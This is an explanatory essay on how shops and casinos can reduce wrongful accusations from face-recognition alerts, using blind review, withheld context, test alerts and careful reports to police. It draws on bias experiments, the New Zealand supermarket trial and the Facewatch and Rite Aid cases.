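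### Comparing the faces before reading the accusation

A fingerprint examiner who has already seen a suspect's print may start to find its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. Forensic scientists developed linear sequential unmasking to prevent this. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and records its features, then looks at the suspect's print and documents any change to the first analysis. An expanded version also withholds facts irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession, and delays relevant but suggestive ones. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards this order partly because an official review had found circular reasoning behind its false identification of Brandon Mayfield.

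In a shop, a guard would first look at the live picture and note anything distinctive, such as a scar or the shape of an ear. The software would then show the watchlist photograph, and the guard would record "same person", "different person" or "unsure". The software would show the name and the alleged theft only after the guard had recorded an answer.

Delaying a suggestive fact may not stop it from influencing the final decision. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people, most with no experience of the task, to assess the risk that a fictional man imprisoned for rape would reoffend. Participants filled in a short checklist that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, and learned that the man's risk was below average. Some also read facts the checklist does not use, such as his lack of empathy for the victim. Everyone then said whether they would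 put his risk above, below or at the checklist's figure.

| When participants read the irrelevant facts | Share who departed from the checklist |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| After filling in the checklist | 72% |
| Before filling in the checklist | 76% |

Nearly everyone who changed the figure raised it. Withholding the facts had a large effect, while delaying them had almost none. *Blind to the Truth* reports a similar result with 467 people who assessed a victim's statement. Background information did not change their scores on four criteria, but it strongly affected their final judgement of the statement's credibility, even when they read it after scoring.

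Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, who support sequential unmasking, objected that the expanded method requires examiners to exclude irrelevant facts, not just postpone them. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) reply in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that psychologists who assess offenders get little guidance on which facts to consider and probably often use irrelevant ones. They also accept that their participants were not experts and that the complete method still needs testing in their field.

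The facts a guard needs to compare two faces are much clearer, so a shop can follow the stricter version. The shop should also let a guard change "same person" to "different person", but not the reverse. For example, a guard who has recorded "different person" should not be able to change that answer after learning that the man on the watchlist is violent. This rule follows from the results, but neither experiment tested it. In both, people made their final decision after they had seen everything.

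*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a mathematical model by William Thompson which shows that irrelevant information can raise the risk of convicting an innocent person by leading examiners to accept weaker matches. Some examiners argue, however, that context makes their decisions more accurate. In a shop, knowing what theft a person on the watchlist is accused of cannot help a guard tell whether a customer is that person, because the accusation is the same whoever the customer is. Other context is useful. If the person on the watchlist has a tattoo on his hand, the guard should check whether the customer has it too.

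Hiding these facts takes little effort, but guards may need to know about past violence before they approach somebody. The software can show them that history once they have recorded their answers. Hiding the facts will not work on a guard who remembers the theft.

### Hiding the score

Stewart and Kukucka propose that face recognition software should hide its scores and show candidates in random order. Alternatively, it could reveal the scores only after the reviewer has recorded a decision, and log any change to it. They did not test either version.

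The case for hiding scores is weaker than the case for hiding accusations. In their experiment, random scores did not change whom people picked, and the Londoners who saw scores were less inclined to answer "match" than those who did not. A shop's alert also usually shows only one candidate, and the guard already knows from the alert that the software found a match, so hiding the score hides only part of the software's result.

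A reasonable compromise is to show the score after the guard has answered, and let it change the answer only from "same person" to "unsure". A score just above the threshold would then still serve as a warning, but a high score could not overturn a guard's rejection of a match.

### A second reviewer who does not know the first answer

Many companies ask a second employee to confirm a match. In a blind review, the second employee sees the same photographs but not the first employee's answer, and the alert goes further only if both record "same person". In the London police vans, by contrast, officers intervened whenever they disagreed.

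Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, tested how knowing an earlier answer affects people's decisions. They showed 195 online volunteers 36 short videos that imitated security footage. Some videos came with a statement that somebody exceptionally good at recognising faces had, or had not, matched the person to a photograph. The volunteers then saw the photograph and decided for themselves. When the photograph showed the person in the video, a statement that it matched made them more accurate, more confident and faster. Volunteers with better memories for faces were no less influenced by the statements.

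The statement helped in those trials because it was correct. But its influence also means a quick, confident second "yes" may largely repeat the first. The experiment supports keeping the second reviewer blind, although it did not compare blind and ordinary reviews.

Discussion can help too. Curley and colleagues cite experiments by Dowsett and Burton in which people matched faces better in pairs than alone, perhaps because the weaker member of each pair adopted the stronger one's answer. Two guards could get both benefits by recording their answers separately before talking, as long as the discussion can stop an alert but not reinstate one.

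Blind review does not make it easier to tell apart two people who look alike. In the illustrative casino, 34% of the alerts that two guards confirmed were correct. If blinding cut the share of the first guard's mistakes that the second repeats from 80% to 60%, about 40% would be correct. At 12 alerts a day and a minute for each, the second guard's review would take only 12 minutes a day, but the confirmed alerts would still be far too unreliable to justify an arrest.

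Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires a second check for software that identifies people at a distance by comparing them with a database. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The article does not expressly bar the second person from knowing the first one's answer.

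The rule does not cover software that only checks whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate. EU or national law can also waive the requirement for a second person in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The police, who can arrest people, can therefore sometimes use an exception that is not available to shops. The rule was due to start on August 2, 2026, but according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU has postponed it and the other duties for this class of high-risk system until December 2, 2027.

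### Putting known false alerts in the queue

Guards know that the software has found a match whenever they see an alert, so they can't judge the photographs entirely independently. A company can change this by mixing in test alerts that it knows to be false. It would use pairs of photographs that the software once matched but that later evidence proved to show different people, and present them like live alerts. The software would reveal the test as soon as the guard answered, so that nobody went looking for a customer who was not there.

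Airports use a version of this method. Software adds pictures of imaginary weapons to X-rays of real luggage and immediately tells screeners if they missed one. Stewart and Kukucka compare police face searches to a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer, because everyone on the list is a possible suspect. They suggest a similar method in which police could add lookalikes who had died before the crime, so an examiner who picked one would have made an obvious mistake.

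Test alerts matter most when the software is accurate. In the version of the casino where 95% of alerts are right, a guard meets a false alert about every ten days and could easily get used to pressing "same person". Papesh and Goldinger's experiment found that people miss more mismatched faces when mismatches are rare. One test alert a day would raise the share of false alerts the guard sees from about 5% to 38%. That should make the guard more careful, but how much is uncertain, because spotting lookalikes is hard even for people paying attention.

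The tests would also measure how often guards accept false matches, which a company cannot learn from live alerts alone. A precise estimate takes time because it requires many test alerts. If a guard accepts 8 of 20 test alerts, the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%. If the guard accepts 40 of 100, the range narrows to about 30% to 50%.

A company could easily run the tests badly. If the wrong faces are too easy to spot, guards will score well and still accept real lookalikes. Guards may also learn to recognise repeated photographs. A test alert that reaches the police by mistake could get somebody arrested.

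### Making reviewers look for reasons against the match

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps that interrupt people before they accept a computer's advice. A form might make them give their own answer before they see the advice, or ask them why the advice could be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which asking people why an AI might be wrong reduced overreliance significantly more than ordinary explanations did. Participants often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, so busy guards might well skip them.

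*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews several experiments and reports that having people answer before they see the AI's recommendation has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, at least in one-off decisions. But in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations, especially among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

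Explanations from the software can make people more likely to accept its mistakes. Across five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance on the AI only when checking its answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. A guard can quickly check a note that the barred man is five inches shorter than the customer, but a statement that two noses have similar proportions still leaves the guard to compare the faces.

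Writing down reasons is not enough by itself either. All the participants in *Bias is persistent* had to justify their decisions. Of the 140 who had read the irrelevant facts, raised the man's risk and given a reason the researchers could classify, 109 cited those facts. The requirement did not remove the bias, and the experiment cannot show whether it helped, because there was no comparison group that did not have to give reasons.

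A form should therefore ask for a fact that could prove the match wrong and what the guard found when checking it, rather than accept an answer like "I compared the faces carefully". An answer like "He showed a licence in another name, and his player's card has three years of visits" should be enough to dismiss the alert.

### Shops that check every match

New Zealand has some of the most detailed figures on shops that combine face recognition with human review. Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket cooperative, tested the technology in 25 shops between February and September 2024, and two trained employees were supposed to verify each match. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* reports that the cameras scanned faces nearly 226 million times, counting repeat scans, and produced 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of them, or 69%.

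Staff approached the person after about half of the alerts. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024) says staff approached the wrong person nine times, or in about 1% of approaches, and asked two of those people to leave. The company's evaluator attributed all nine mistakes to the human process.

The true number may be higher. Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* quotes the commissioner's full report, which estimated up to 13 failures of verification. These included cases where two employees had not verified the match and cases where staff found out afterwards that they had the wrong person, so the figure does not show how often two people checked properly and were both wrong. Store notes on another 104 cases were unclear, and Sagen counts all 117 as potential failures. Many of the 104 may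 have been correct matches that staff forgot to record, but nobody can now tell. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* reports that staff spoke to only about half of the people the system flagged, so some mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

After two people suffered harm, Foodstuffs raised its facial recognition threshold from 90% to 92.5% and improved its procedures. New Zealand's privacy commissioner found no further harmful incidents, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. This is encouraging, but with only two people harmed before the changes, the improvement could easily be luck.

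The evaluator estimated that the system had cut serious harmful behaviour by 16%, or about 100 incidents, but this estimate is also uncertain because many of the comparison shops stopped reporting regularly. The evaluator thought the system had probably made false approaches more likely too, since staff were approaching more people. Preventing 100 assaults and other serious incidents could justify nine wrong approaches if staff only ask people to leave, but those approaches would be much harder to justify if each one led to an arrest.

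Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) sets out the current procedure. The threshold is now 93%, and staff act only if two trained employees find the faces "reasonably identical". Two employees must also check the evidence and the photograph before they add anyone to a watchlist. The company reviews the lists every quarter and removes entries that cause too many false alerts. It gives police information from the system only when the law compels it to. But the document does not require the two employees who compare the faces to decide separately, or require the company to hide the watchlist's description of the person's behaviour until they have decided.

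More than 125 retailers in Britain use a system from Facewatch. When wrongly accused shoppers complained, the company replied that three errors were extremely rare among more than 500,000 alerts a year, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026). But those three were only the errors in the cases under discussion. Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) says the campaign group had been in contact with 21 wrongly flagged people over the previous year. Others may have left the shop without complaining.

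The company's own accuracy figure also implies more than three errors. Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches* reports 99.98% accuracy with two algorithms and human review. If this is the share of alerts that are right, about 100 a year are wrong. There could be far more errors if it is the share of shoppers not on a list whom the system correctly clears, because it would then wrongly flag 200 in every million such shoppers.

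Better face matching would not have prevented some of the known mistakes. A shopper named Long, whom the retailer B&M accused of theft, had bought £7 worth of cat treats on the earlier visit that staff reviewed. The system may have recognised him correctly, in which case the mistake was putting him on the watchlist. A former guard at a shop that used Facewatch has also alleged that shops added innocent people for "malicious reasons". Requiring a second person to see evidence of the theft before anyone is added to the list might catch either problem, which checking the faces again cannot do.

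Retail Systems' *Retailers' AI facial recognition technology 'falsely accusing' shoppers of theft* reports that Facewatch blames human error in the shops for the cases it has discussed. Even if that is true, it does not make the system more reliable for the shopper. If a company cites human review as a safeguard, it should include the reviewers' mistakes in its error rate. Sainsbury's went further and suspended face recognition at a London store after the system led staff there to eject an innocent customer, Matt Arnold, according to OECD's *Sainsbury's Suspends Facial Recognition AI After Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation* (2026).

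These mistakes will matter more if shops send matches straight to the police. In July 2026, Facewatch announced a service that will call police when one of the most serious offenders enters a participating shop. The company's chief executive says the system delivers alerts within four seconds. Anyone reviewing a match in that time could glance at two faces but not look for evidence against the match.

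### What the company should tell the police

A useful report would separate what employees saw from what the software concluded. For example, a casino might write:

"Our software matched a customer to a man we barred in March. Two guards compared the photographs separately and think they show the same man. The camera was above him and the picture is blurred. Of the last 100 matches our guards confirmed, 30 proved right. He has shown us a valid licence in another name, and we have not checked his player's card."

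A casino's report to police should include both photographs, the name of whoever compared them, and the error rate from the casino's own alerts, not the vendor's laboratory figure. An officer who received the report would know what to do next, and the casino might decide while writing it that it had no reason to call the police.

The most important part of the form is probably the facts against the match. Volunteers trusted a match about equally whether they thought a computer or a person had made it, and Detroit police arrested Robert Williams despite the warning on his match report, so adding "this came from software" may change little. Companies could also fill the rest of the form with standard phrases that nobody reads. In an emergency, an employee should first phone to report what people have seen, then send the written report.

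### Withdrawing a wrong alert and learning from it

A correction has to reach everyone who received the alert. At Kenwood High School, the officers who handcuffed Taki Allen never received the cancellation. One remedy is to give each alert a number and a single online page that shows whether it is still active. People who forward the alert would send the link instead of a copy, and police would check the page just before a stop, an arrest or a warrant application. The company would also send any correction directly to each recipient and ask for confirmation.

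This would cost little for a company with a few reports a month, but it works only if people look at the page. An officer might also copy the name into a police file, which the company cannot correct. Police would have to find and correct their own copies and send the correction to any other force they had informed.

The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 without testing its accuracy beforehand or tracking false matches afterwards. The software sometimes matched customers to people whose alleged offences had taken place thousands of miles away, or flagged the same person at dozens of shops across the country. Comparing the alerts could have revealed these problems. Rite Aid later adopted a system that let employees report a "bad match" and told them to do so, but allegedly did not make sure that they did. Some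 employees called the police on customers because of false alerts.

Rite Aid settled in December 2023, so no court ruled on the allegations. Besides banning the company from using face recognition for five years, the order requires it to tell people when it adds them to a database used for alerts or acts against them because of an alert. It must also investigate complaints, answer them in writing, and stop using any alert system whose risks it cannot control. National Law Review's *FTC Settlement with Rite Aid Mandates AI System Assessment* counts about 40 technical requirements in the order's system assessment. None of the duties in the FTC's announcement concerns what a company must tell the police.

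The duty to notify people could correct many mistakes, because they often have the best evidence of their innocence. But the notice has to come quickly. B&M staff told Long that the footage that cleared him was three days from deletion, according to Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition*. A shop that accuses somebody should keep the relevant footage until the dispute is over.

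Police should also tell the company whether fingerprints, records or other independent evidence showed that its alert had identified the right person. An arrest alone doesn't show this, since police arrested Killinger too. The company should count unresolved cases separately, because treating every alert without a complaint as correct would make its system look more accurate than it is.

### A model procedure for a shop or casino

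The procedure below combines these remedies and applies to a match that involves no immediate danger. It has not been tested as a whole.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Two employees check the evidence and the photograph before adding anyone to the watchlist. | Existing practice at Foodstuffs, and reasoning from known mistakes |
| 2. After an alert, a guard compares the faces without seeing the score, name or alleged offence, and records an answer. | Experiments on other tasks support withholding irrelevant facts; evidence on hiding scores is mixed |
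| 3. A second guard does the same without knowing the first answer. If either guard has doubts, they drop the alert. | Experiments show that an earlier answer sways people; the rule for doubts is reasoning |
| 4. The guards look for a fact that could disprove the match, such as height, identification or purchase records. | Reasoning about independent evidence; experiments on cognitive forcing are mixed |
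| 5. If nothing contradicts the match, staff may speak to the person or ask them to leave, but do not detain them on the match alone. | Reasoning about the harm of a mistake |
| 6. Staff call the police only if they have seen a crime or have independent evidence of who the person is. They report the software's role and all the evidence against the match. | Reasoning from wrongful arrests |
| 7. The company keeps the footage, and police check that the alert is still active before they act. | Reasoning from known failures |
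| 8. The company records outcomes and uses test alerts to measure how often guards accept false matches. | Practice in airports; untested for shop guards |

A small shop with one guard on duty could send the photographs to a second reviewer elsewhere. If nobody is available, the guard can still watch for theft and call the police about anything the customer actually does.
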